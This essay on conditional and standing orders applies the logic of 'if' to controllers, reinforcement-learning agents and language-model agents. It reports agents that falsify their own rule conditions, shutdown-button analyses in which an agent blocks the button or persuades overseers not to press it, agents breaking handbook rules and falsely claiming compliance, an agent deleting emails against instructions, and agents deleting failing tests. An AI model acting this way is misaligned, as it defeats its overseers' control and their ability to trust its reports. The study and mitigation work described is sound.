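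Allowing for exceptions conflicts with combining two plausible rules. The first lets us replace a condition with a logically equivalent one. The second says that an order with "or" in its condition normally applies to each alternative. For example, "if it rains or is cold, wear a coat" requires a coat if it rains and a coat if it is cold. Now, "it rains" is logically equivalent to "it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind". By the first rule, "if it rains, take an umbrella" therefore becomes "if it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella". By the second, this implies "if it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella", which the speaker didn't want. Fine keeps the second rule and gives up the first.

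Standing orders are especially likely to meet unforeseen circumstances, because they stay in force for a long time and the speaker is often away when they apply. Suppose the lodger left the window open on that one rainy day in June because he smelled gas. On the indefeasible reading, his score is still 5 of 6, though he has an excellent excuse. On the defeasible reading, the order did not apply that day, so his score is 5 of 5.

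The second score seems fairer to him, but it leaves room for abuse. A lodger who treats every inconvenience as a countervailing circumstance could claim a perfect record no matter how often the carpet got wet. The householder can guard against this by recording that it rained, that the window was open, and the reason given, then deciding for herself whether to count the day. The test for preventing a condition also works here. If he could have asked her, she would have let him leave the window open because of the gas, but not just for fresh air.

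What the lodger knew also matters. Fine thinks the defeasible reading fits the view that an order depends on the agent's information, since the order then tells the agent what to do unless he has information that counts against following it. A lodger with a heavy cold who couldn't smell the gas was right to close the window, even though closing it made the room more dangerous. The householder can then add "unless there's a gas leak" to the order and buy a detector, but the lodger will still have to judge other possible exceptions, such as wet paint, smoke from the kitchen or a bird trapped in the room.

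## Automated systems that prevent the condition of their own rules

A lodger who is unsure about an exception can think about what the householder wants, but a program that searches for the best way to satisfy a formula uses only the formula. If the formula is a material conditional, the program can satisfy it by making its condition false. Edgington invented the nurse with the pillow as an objection to a theory, but engineers' tools regularly produce machines that behave the same way.

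### Robots that block the way

Reactive synthesis builds controllers automatically. An engineer writes down what the controller may assume about its surroundings (the condition) and what it must guarantee in return (the required act). A tool then looks for a controller that makes "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" true. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises his team's owners to win a match as long as none of his players gets injured. He can keep that promise by winning, or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

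Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The synthesis tool controls a robot that starts in the lower right corner and must keep visiting that corner and the upper left one forever. The other robot starts in the lower left, and the tool may assume that it will keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners. Without this assumption the task would be impossible, because the other robot could block the middle forever.

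A sensible controller lets the other robot pass and then crosses. A synthesis tool called slugs instead produced a controller that waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the conditional is true, even though the controlled robot never visits the upper left. If the other robot is slow to set off, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead.

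Bloem and colleagues trace such results to how the tools rank outcomes, and they describe two other rankings. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hold | Broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fail | Met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fail | Broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard column gives the two-valued reading. The error-resilient column addresses a controller that stops working toward its goal once an assumption fails, such as a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at once that ignores every plane when too many arrive. The error-resilient reading still gives the coach a reason to injure someone, because doing so raises his score from 0 to 1 when he is about to lose with a healthy team.

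The cooperative column removes that temptation, since he would drop from 0.25 to 0. But it encodes a preference that the condition hold, not a ban on interference. A coach who could win only by injuring a player would still do it, because 0.75 is more than 0.25. The preference also suits only some orders. For the window order, the column ranks rain with the window open above a dry day with the window open, and no householder would agree. It fits the restaurant owner better, since she wants customers to call.

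Another remedy keeps the scores unchanged but forbids the controller to break a guarantee before its environment has broken an assumption. Suppose a device must grant every request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. If the device never grants anything, these assumptions cannot both hold. The stricter rule excludes this device because it misses a grant before any assumption is broken. But if the device only has to grant each request *eventually*, it never breaks its guarantee at any particular moment, so the rule still lets it withhold grants forever.

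In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) require that the environment be able to make an assumption true whatever the controller does. This rules out assumptions that the controller can falsify, but it also rules out the one about the other robot, since any robot in so small a maze can block a corner. The engineer would then have a task with no solution. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found that none did everything they wanted, which included helping the assumptions hold and meeting the guarantees when the assumptions hold.

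Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the controller always leave the other robot some way to keep visiting its corners, at every point in every run. Formally, if L is the set of runs that the controller allows and A is the set of runs in which the assumptions hold, every beginning of a run in L must also be the beginning of a run that is in both L and A. With this requirement, their algorithm finds the sensible controller for the maze. Its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the standard algorithm's, roughly with the square of the number of states.

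Checking whether a controller obeys the ban requires looking at what it would have allowed, much as Fine judges a plan and not just an outcome. The ban therefore can't be written as another formula about what happens in a run. If the other robot never reaches its corner, the log may look the same whether that robot was blocked or never tried. The ban is also fairly weak, since it requires only that the other robot can still succeed, so a controller that delays it by an hour each time complies.

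### Rewarding an agent when its rule does not apply

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that maximizes its expected total reward. One method of making such agents follow rules is the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The method gives the agent extra reward whenever a formula in temporal logic is satisfied.

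Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, tried this with conditional rules. Their agent is a merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. One rule is that if the merchant is at a tree, it must not take wood. The merchant satisfies the material conditional, and so collects the bonus, at every step it spends away from trees. In their experiments, agents with bonuses of this kind went round in circles to make the game last longer.

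A small version shows why no bonus works. The merchant earns 50 points for each item it gathers and 100 for each it sells. It starts in an area with bandits, where it can fight its way out or make fifteen hopeless attempts to escape and then lose 50 points. Rewards shrink by a tenth with each step of delay. For the merchant not to gather the wood, the bonus must be more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.14. For it to go to market instead of staying with the bandits to collect bonuses, the bonus must be less than about 59.99.

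Neufeld and colleagues solve this by giving no points for compliance and deducting points for violations. With the same three policies, the penalty still has to be more than 103.14, but it no longer has an upper limit, because staying with the bandits now earns nothing and loses 50 points at the end.

With this change, the merchant gets nothing when the rule doesn't apply and nothing when it satisfies a triggered rule. Satisfied and untriggered steps still score the same, and only the zero point has moved. If every game had the same number of steps, the change would subtract the same amount from every policy's score and make no difference to what the agent learns. The three-valued reading would need a separate score for untriggered steps.

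| Scheme | Satisfied | Untriggered | Violated | What the agent may gain by doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for compliance | +r | +r | 0 | Prolonging the game |
| Penalty for violations | 0 | 0 | −r | Avoiding the condition, if the required act is costly |
| Bonus only when triggered | +r | 0 | −r | Triggering the condition repeatedly |

An agent under the last scheme would seek out trees to leave them standing. So a third value in the score doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the condition, and may only change whether it prevents the condition or brings it about.

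Under the penalty scheme an agent may still avoid the condition, and sometimes the designer wants it to. In another of Neufeld and colleagues' experiments, a "pacifist" merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 if bandits attack it there and it doesn't hand over its goods. The merchant gives up its goods in one such area that the map forces it to cross, and goes around a second that it can avoid. Here the designer has stated a separate rule against making the condition true. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests a smaller penalty for breaking the weaker of two conflicting rules, to give an agent a reason to avoid situations where they conflict.

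In other cases, avoiding the condition defeats the purpose of having the agent. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) showed how to calculate penalties from a strict ranking of rules, and proved that the resulting policy minimizes violations, with later violations counting for less. But a policy that never lets a rule apply has no violations. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that a self-driving car whose highest-ranked rule is to avoid collisions would stay in the garage. They relax the ranking so that a large gain in a lower-ranked aim can outweigh a slight increase in violations of a higher-ranked one. This gives the car a reason to go out, and in that sense encodes a preference that the condition hold.

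They tested their method on the arcade game Pac-Man. In one pair of rules, the first forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts, and the second, which takes priority, requires him to eat one before his score reaches 100. With one learning algorithm, the agent ate about one ghost per game and missed the deadline in fewer than 4% of games, which is roughly what the ranking calls for. With another, it ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game and missed the deadline in 41% of games. So in about half of its games it broke neither rule, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. Its average score was 44, compared with 909 for the first agent.

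These figures don't show whether the second agent kept its score down or got caught early. It won only 18% of its games, so bad play must explain some of the result, and the penalties treat both cases the same. An agent can indefinitely put off a deadline that depends on its own score. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) points out that agents trained with temporal logic can also pass vacuously. A low violation count, like the lodger's score, therefore needs to be read alongside the number of times the rule's condition was met.

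### Agents that create their own exceptions

An agent can also avoid a rule with an exception by making the exception true. "Keep to the speed limit unless you are running late" applies only to a tram that is on time, so a tram can escape it by becoming late. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance, in which the agent never directly violates the rule but uses a loophole to get round its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside. It also cites a Pac-Man that may eat a ghost only in self-defence when an orange one is next to it. Since eating ghosts earns points, Pac-Man has a reason to move next to orange ghosts.

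Alcaraz's definition takes account of how the exception came about. An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent should not cause an exception and then take advantage of it, unless it was pursuing another legitimate goal that it couldn't reach any other way. Even if something else caused the exception, the agent should follow the rule if it can still reach its goal that way. For example, a car may drive on the pavement if the road is blocked and there is no detour.

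Alcaraz's simplest remedy, Lex, ranks actions first by violations, then by how little they depart from rules whose exceptions the agent itself caused, and last by reward. Two extended versions, Lex-C and Lex-O, also take account of the agent's goals. Alcaraz tested all of them on six small cases.

| Method | Cases handled correctly | Cases handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 | 5 |
| Lex | 4 | 2 |
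| Lex-C | 5 | 1 |
| Lex-O | 6 | 0 |

In one case, a tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds to make up the time. Under Lex, it leaves on schedule. If the stop is so busy that serving more people is a goal in its own right, the tram may wait, but it has to make up the time by shortening its next stop instead of speeding.

Lex treats the speed limit as still in force for a tram that made itself late, though it doesn't forbid the tram to become late. The German Civil Code similarly treats a blocked condition as satisfied. That rule worked badly for the nurse, but it works well here because a speed limit also protects pedestrians from late trams.

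Lex-C and Lex-O differ in one case, in which a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared local pool. Suppose it uses less because it is giving some to its neighbours, and then buys cheap electricity to store. Alcaraz thinks this is fine, and Lex-O allows it. He adds that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which gets all six cases right on that view. The test results can't settle whether someone may profit from an exception that they created for a good reason. Alcaraz judged the results by the same criteria that he used to design the methods, so a perfect score shows only that Lex-O carries out his definition.

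### The shutdown button

Suppose a designer gives an agent the order "if someone presses the button, shut down". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked what utility function would make an agent follow such an order. A utility function is a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for the agent. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), they required the function to give the agent a reason to shut down after a press, but no reason to prevent a press or cause one.

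Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after someone presses the button is worth 3, and carrying on after a press is worth 0. The agent will therefore shut down if anyone presses the button. The chance of a press is 0.4, and the agent can block the button, which lowers its payoff by 1.

- If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2.
- If it blocks the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9.

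The agent therefore blocks the button. A heavier penalty for ignoring a press would make no difference, because a blocked button can't be pressed. The agent obeys the order on the two-valued reading and leaves it untriggered on the three-valued one, and neither reading gives it a reason to stop blocking the button.

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 principle of utility indifference is to compensate the agent for shutting down. The table shows the effect of different amounts of compensation, assuming the agent can also press the shutdown button itself without losing any utility.

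| Compensation | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 9 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 9 | 12 |

A compensation of 4.5 is enough to cancel the gain from blocking only because blocking reduces the agent's utility by 1. If it reduced utility by only 0.5, the agent would block again. At 7, a press makes no difference to the agent, so it would not give up even a little utility to prevent one. Above 7, it would rather press the button itself. Utility indifference works by removing the agent's stake in whether the condition holds. It does not encode a third value, a ban on interference, or a wish that the condition hold.

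The right amount of compensation depends on what the task is worth. If the task is worth 14 and the compensation stays at 7, leaving the button alone yields 12.4 and blocking it yields 13. The designer could instead top up the agent's payoff to whatever it would have received without shutting down, but the result depends on when the agent estimates that amount. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers using what the agent expects once it is told to shut down. Suppose that by then things have gone badly and the task is worth only 6. The top-up brings the value of shutting down to 6, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, and blocking it is still the better option. The paper suggests using what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which in this example is 10.

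*Human Control* (2023) points out that even with a perfect top-up, the agent doesn't prepare for a possible shutdown. Suppose it could give up 0.5 to arrange a tidy stop, raising the value of shutdown from 3 to 5. Without the top-up this would be worthwhile, because it would raise the agent's expected value from 7.2 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 7.5. With the top-up, the agent gets 10 however untidily it stops, so preparing would only lose it 0.5. For the same reason, it may build helper programs that keep running after it shuts down. Soares and colleagues had proved that the designs they considered did not ensure that an agent's helpers and successors would respect the button, and concluded that the problem was still wide open.

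*Human Control* also proves that utility indifference works under certain conditions. The person at the button must be paying attention, the agent must remain able to shut everything down, including its helpers, and caution must not reduce the agent's utility. The preparation example fails the last condition, and in practice many precautions reduce utility.

A designer who bans interference does not need to compensate the agent exactly. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes an agent that would prefer nobody to press the button but recognises duties not to interfere with a press and to comply with one. These duties rule out blocking, so the agent accepts an expected 7.2. The paper concedes that such an agent will have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties. One might be to persuade the person at the button not to press it. If that reduced the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1, the agent could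 expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, more than it would get by blocking. The designer therefore has to decide which kinds of persuasion count as interference, whereas a fully compensated agent would have no reason to try any.

A ban on *causing* a press may go too far. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, the agent must try neither to prevent a press nor to cause one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the ban on preventing requests to shut down, though only in specified circumstances. It drops the ban on causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Similarly, the office worker who set off the fire alarm to go home early misused it, but a colleague who had seen smoke would have been right to do so. Compensation can't separate these cases because it depends only on whether someone pressed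 the button, not on whether there was a good reason to.

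## Triggered and standing instructions given to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and send messages. It usually receives its rules in plain English, whereas the robots in the maze and the merchant at the tree received theirs as formulas and rewards. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models carry out if-then rules, lists typical examples, including "If the user mentions a refund, route to billing; else to support." No formula defines "if" in that rule, so the agent has to work out its meaning from the words, as the lodger does.

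### Where the instructions are kept

Developers put many of these rules in the system prompt, a text that the model reads before the user's first message. Programmers also keep instruction files alongside their code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the start of each session. It also saves notes on the user's preferences, such as "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing software). *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) calls a preference like this a standing rule if it settles a decision that will recur in the agent's future tasks.

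The idea of standing instructions predates these products. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe et al., 2023) introduced a dataset in which each user had about ten standing instructions, for example about airlines and seating class. On average, only two were relevant to a request, and sometimes none were.

Anthropic describes its instruction files and saved notes as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and tries to follow them, but nothing guarantees that it will. If two instructions conflict, the model "may pick one arbitrarily", and a project's rules don't outrank the user's own.

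Some rules in these files have a condition that software checks. A programmer can attach a rule to certain files, and Claude Code shows the rule to the model only when the model opens a matching file. If the programmer makes a formatting mistake in the lines that name those files, Claude Code ignores those lines and always loads the rule, so the instruction becomes unconditional.

Users can also schedule instructions. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, one-time reminders delete themselves after running, while recurring tasks run a final time after seven days and then delete themselves. If a recurring task comes due several times while the agent is busy, it runs only once afterwards. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, skips a task if the computer is asleep and runs it when the computer wakes, according to a notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI's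 *Automações* (2026) describes similar scheduled tasks in the company's programming agent, Codex, such as writing a review every Friday.

Finally, a programmer can write a hook, a command that Claude Code itself runs when a particular event occurs, such as the agent editing a file, asking for permission or finishing its work. Some events occur once per session, some once per turn, and some every time the agent uses a tool, so the choice of event also determines what counts as an occasion.

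### Who has to notice the trigger

Suppose a programmer wants the agent to format every file it edits. If she puts this rule in the instruction file, the model has to retain it and identify each edit as a trigger. She could instead write a hook, so that software detects the edit and runs the formatting program regardless of what the model does next. Many instructions rely partly on the model and partly on software.

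| Instruction | Who detects the trigger | Who performs the required act |
|---|---|---|
| A line in a file: "after you edit a file, format it" | The model | The model |
| A scheduled task: "every five minutes, check whether the site is live and tell me if it is" | Software detects the time, and the model checks the site | The model |
| A hook that formats each edited file | Software | Software |
| A hook that asks a second model, whenever the agent stops, whether the work is complete | Software detects the stop, and the second model judges the work | Software sends the agent back to work if it isn't |

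A hook runs whenever the event its programmer named occurs, but it detects only that event. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* points out that a hook on the agent's editing tools will miss a file that the agent changes with a shell command. To catch every change, a programmer can scan all the files at the end of each turn. A hook can also crash, and if it was meant to block a dangerous command, the command usually goes ahead unless the programmer has chosen to have failures block it.

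A model can recognise events that nobody could list in advance, such as a customer hinting that she wants her money back, but it may miss them or see them where there are none. Tests of language models measure these two errors unequally.

### Tests that leave out untriggered instructions

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and contained about 12 separate requirements each. Some requirements were conditional, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword *paper*". Twelve of the fifteen models tested met between 35% and 42% of the conditional requirements, compared with 53% to 60% of those stated plainly. The other three, all small models, did worse on both. These models are now old, so the gap between the two kinds of requirement matters more than the scores.

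Qi and colleagues took the conditional requirements that four of the models had failed, removed the conditions, and retested the models to see whether the conditions had caused the failures. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that in those cases the models had misjudged whether the condition held. In the rest, the models failed to meet the requirement even when it was unconditional.

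Qi and colleagues first check whether a condition holds and leave the requirement out of the score if it doesn't, just as the householder counts only rainy days. If the keyword is required only in answers over 100 words, a model loses no points for adding it to a 50-word answer. Many of these conditions depend on what the model itself writes, so a model can also avoid the keyword without losing points by keeping its answers under 100 words.

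*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested instructions that a model has to carry out later in its answer, such as ending with a set phrase. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% when the model also had to solve a problem. It fell most for instructions about the end of the answer and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something. That makes sense, since a model can comply with many prohibitions without remembering them. The study didn't include cases in which an instruction's trigger never occurred.

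### Tests that count false alarms

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both triggered and untriggered cases. In a typical triggered case, a user mentions that her cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says she has arrived. The assistant should remind her about the cello. In the untriggered version, the user has already dealt with the problem, or it no longer exists because the facts have changed, and the assistant should not raise it.

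| Model | Gave the reminder when needed | Kept quiet when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 90% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98% | 44% |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models with the most hits have picked up a habit of always reminding. The study's overall score penalizes this habit only lightly. It covers 976 cases that call for a reminder and 289 that don't, so a program that gave the relevant reminder every time would score 77%. Of the nine models and settings tested on ordinary conversations, only GPT-5.2 with medium or high reasoning effort scored higher.

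Most of these users never asked for a reminder, so the assistant had to infer that they would want one. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding an explicit conditional request, which made GPT-4.1 more likely to give a reminder whether or not the condition held. In cases like the cello's, it gave the reminder every time, up from 57% of the time. In the untriggered cases, it gave no reminder 73% of the time, down from 82%.

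Forgetting explains little of this. In conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-4o correctly answered direct questions such as "Where is the cello?" at least 98% of the time. Yet its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a memory system that treats keeping an intention and recognising when to act on it as separate steps.

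An agent may also have to look for the trigger. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) puts agents through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent does an everyday activity and decides whether any of its 81 tasks is due. One such task is to book an appointment when a slot opens on a website. Each run's score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of due tasks the agent did, FP the number of actions it took that weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed. An agent that does eight of ten due tasks and four things that aren't due scores 16/22, or 73%. Correctly doing nothing adds no points, so an agent that never acts scores zero.

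The best of eight set-ups let the agent decide whether to receive regular prompts to check for news. It averaged 65.1% across eight models, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with it. But no set-up completed more than 17% of the tasks whose trigger the agent could find only by checking something other than the clock, such as its email. Prompting all agents to check every half hour helped a little with these tasks but raised false alarms from 178 to 489. No set-up got even half of the cancelled, changed or rescheduled tasks right.

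Both tests penalise an agent for acting without the trigger, which amounts to reading "if" as "if and only if". That reading suits an order to book an appointment if a slot opens, since nobody wants the agent to book before then, but it doesn't suit the window order. A fair test would penalise acting without the trigger only where the user would object.

*Learning When Skills Work* (2026) counts an agent as right if it performs a learned behaviour when the condition holds and withholds it when it doesn't. It reports an average score of 91.47%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the conditions held.

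### Rules the agent reads and then breaks

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. 592 checks tested whether the agent had done what the handbook required, and 232 tested whether it had avoided doing anything it shouldn't. In one task, three departing employees at a fictional university needed exit interviews, and the calendar already held 283 events. An agent passed only if the calendar ended with exactly 286 events, so scheduling an interview for anyone else meant failure.

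The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check in 36.2% of trials. Allowing one failed check per trial roughly doubled the leading models' scores, so many of the failed trials had only one failed check. In some of the other failed trials, agents carried out a check that the handbook required and then acted against its result, or reported that they had followed the handbook when they hadn't.

Where an agent finds a rule also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as by sending a payment that needed two signatures and had one. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another the agent had to read it in a company document. In half of the runs, the agent also received an instruction not to stop until the task was done, and the software sent it back to work if it stopped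 early.

| Where the rule was | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Models varied widely around these averages. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the rules in documents, and gpt-oss-120b broke 90%. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had been shown the rule before it began using the work tools, so agents seldom broke a rule because they had missed it. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had first written the rule down.

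A common violation was using an emergency procedure when there was no emergency. These agents acted as if the exception applied, whereas the tram that makes itself late causes its exception to apply. Lee and colleagues also ran each task with no rule in force, to identify agents that avoid violations by doing very little. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, had few violations partly because it did so little.

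| Test | Condition not met, and the agent doesn't act | Condition not met, and the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentIF | Left out of the score | No penalty |
| TriggerBench | Correct | Wrong |
| PM-Bench | No effect on the score | False alarm, which lowers the score |
| HANDBOOK.md | Passes the checks for unwanted actions | Fails the trial if a check covers the action |
| Unfinished-Bench (version with no rule) | A sign of too much caution | Permitted |

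### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directed AI alignment work at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it began deleting messages in bulk. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show it running command after command while she asked what it was doing. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

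The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* attributes the deletions to compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. Yue's large inbox set this off, and the summary left out her instruction. CoClaw, a website about the software, cautions that OpenClaw's own documentation doesn't independently confirm this explanation.

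Yue's instruction prohibited deletion until she gave permission. The agent violated it with the first deletion, even though it had lost the text, just as the lodger in the cellar violated his order without hearing the rain. But the loss does affect who was at fault. If the summary dropped the instruction, the fault lies mainly with a design that let an agent keep its power to delete after losing the only limit on it. It would be safer to have software refuse every deletion that the user hasn't approved, so that the emails would be kept even if the agent lost the instruction.

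Claude Code also compacts long conversations. It then rereads the project's main instruction file, but Anthropic warns that an instruction given only in conversation may disappear, and recommends moving it into the file. A hook can also repeat important instructions to the model after every compaction. Neither measure would help the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, because they mostly had the rule in their context.

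### "If a test fails, tell me"

Programmers write tests, short programs that check whether other code works. Suppose a programmer tells her agent, "If a test fails, tell me", and leaves it working on her code.

| What the agent does | What becomes of the order | What else is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a test that fails, and tells her | Satisfied | Nothing |
| Deletes a test before anyone runs it | Untriggered | It interfered with the condition |
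| Runs a test that fails, deletes it and says nothing | Violated | It also removed the evidence |
| Never runs a test that would have failed | Untriggered or violated, depending on what "fails" means | It didn't check |
| Reports a failure that didn't occur | Untriggered | The report is false |

On the two-valued reading, an agent that deletes every test complies perfectly with the instruction, but the agent has no excuse on either reading. If it had asked, "May I delete this test so that I won't have to report it?", the programmer would have refused, though she might well have agreed to delete a test for a feature that no longer exists. If a test had already failed, deleting it didn't undo the failure, and the agent should still have reported it.

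If an agent never runs a test, whether it has violated an order to act when "a test fails" depends on whether that phrase describes an event or a state. If it means that somebody runs the test and it fails, nothing has triggered the order. But programmers also say that a test "is failing" when it would fail if anyone ran it, and in that sense the agent has violated the order. On either reading, the user has a complaint if she was relying on the agent to run the tests, since the order then came with an unstated instruction to check, but not if another program runs them every night and the agent reads the results.

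The order doesn't forbid a false report, just as it doesn't forbid closing the window on a dry day. Unlike closing the window, though, a false report misinforms the programmer, who may go looking for a fault that isn't there. If the agent misread a confusing log, it had the right plan and made a mistake, like Clara when she heard the hose. If it invented the failure, it deceived the programmer, and her objection has nothing to do with the conditional order.

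### Wording that settles the doubtful cases

The programmer can rule out most of this in a few sentences.

| What to settle | What she can write |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "Run all the tests after every change to the code. If one fails, or you can't run them, tell me before you try to fix anything." |
| Repetition | "Report each failing test once, and again only if it passes and then fails." |
| Expiry | "Do this until I merge the branch." (That is, until she adds the finished work to the main code.) |
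| Interference | "Don't delete, skip or change a test without asking me." |
| Silence | "When you finish, say how many tests you ran and how many failed." |

The last line is there because silence could mean that every test passed, that none ran, or that the agent forgot the order. Agents sometimes claim to have complied when they haven't, so she should compare the number with the test program's record.

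She should put these sentences in the project's instruction file, where they will survive compaction. But a line in that file doesn't expire like a scheduled task, so she has to remove it once the work is finished. If she changes her mind earlier, editing the file is safer than only mentioning the change in conversation, because agents coped badly with changed tasks in PM-Bench. She should also avoid telling the agent to finish at all costs. If she wants it to keep working for hours, she can add that stopping to ask about a test is better than finishing without an answer.

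Software can do much of the noticing for the agent. Many teams use a service that runs the tests whenever the code changes, and Anthropic explains that such a service can send a failure into the agent's session. A hook can also run the tests whenever the agent stops and notify the programmer directly. In both cases, the agent can no longer avoid a report by not running the tests.

Deletion needs a separate check, because a missing test can't fail. A hook on the editing tools would miss a test that the agent deleted with a shell command, so the script should list every test file that has changed or disappeared since the work began. The programmer has to read the edited tests herself to see whether the agent corrected a mistake or made a test impossible to fail. For an outright ban, Anthropic recommends its permission settings over a hook that filters commands, since the filter can't always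 determine what a command will do.
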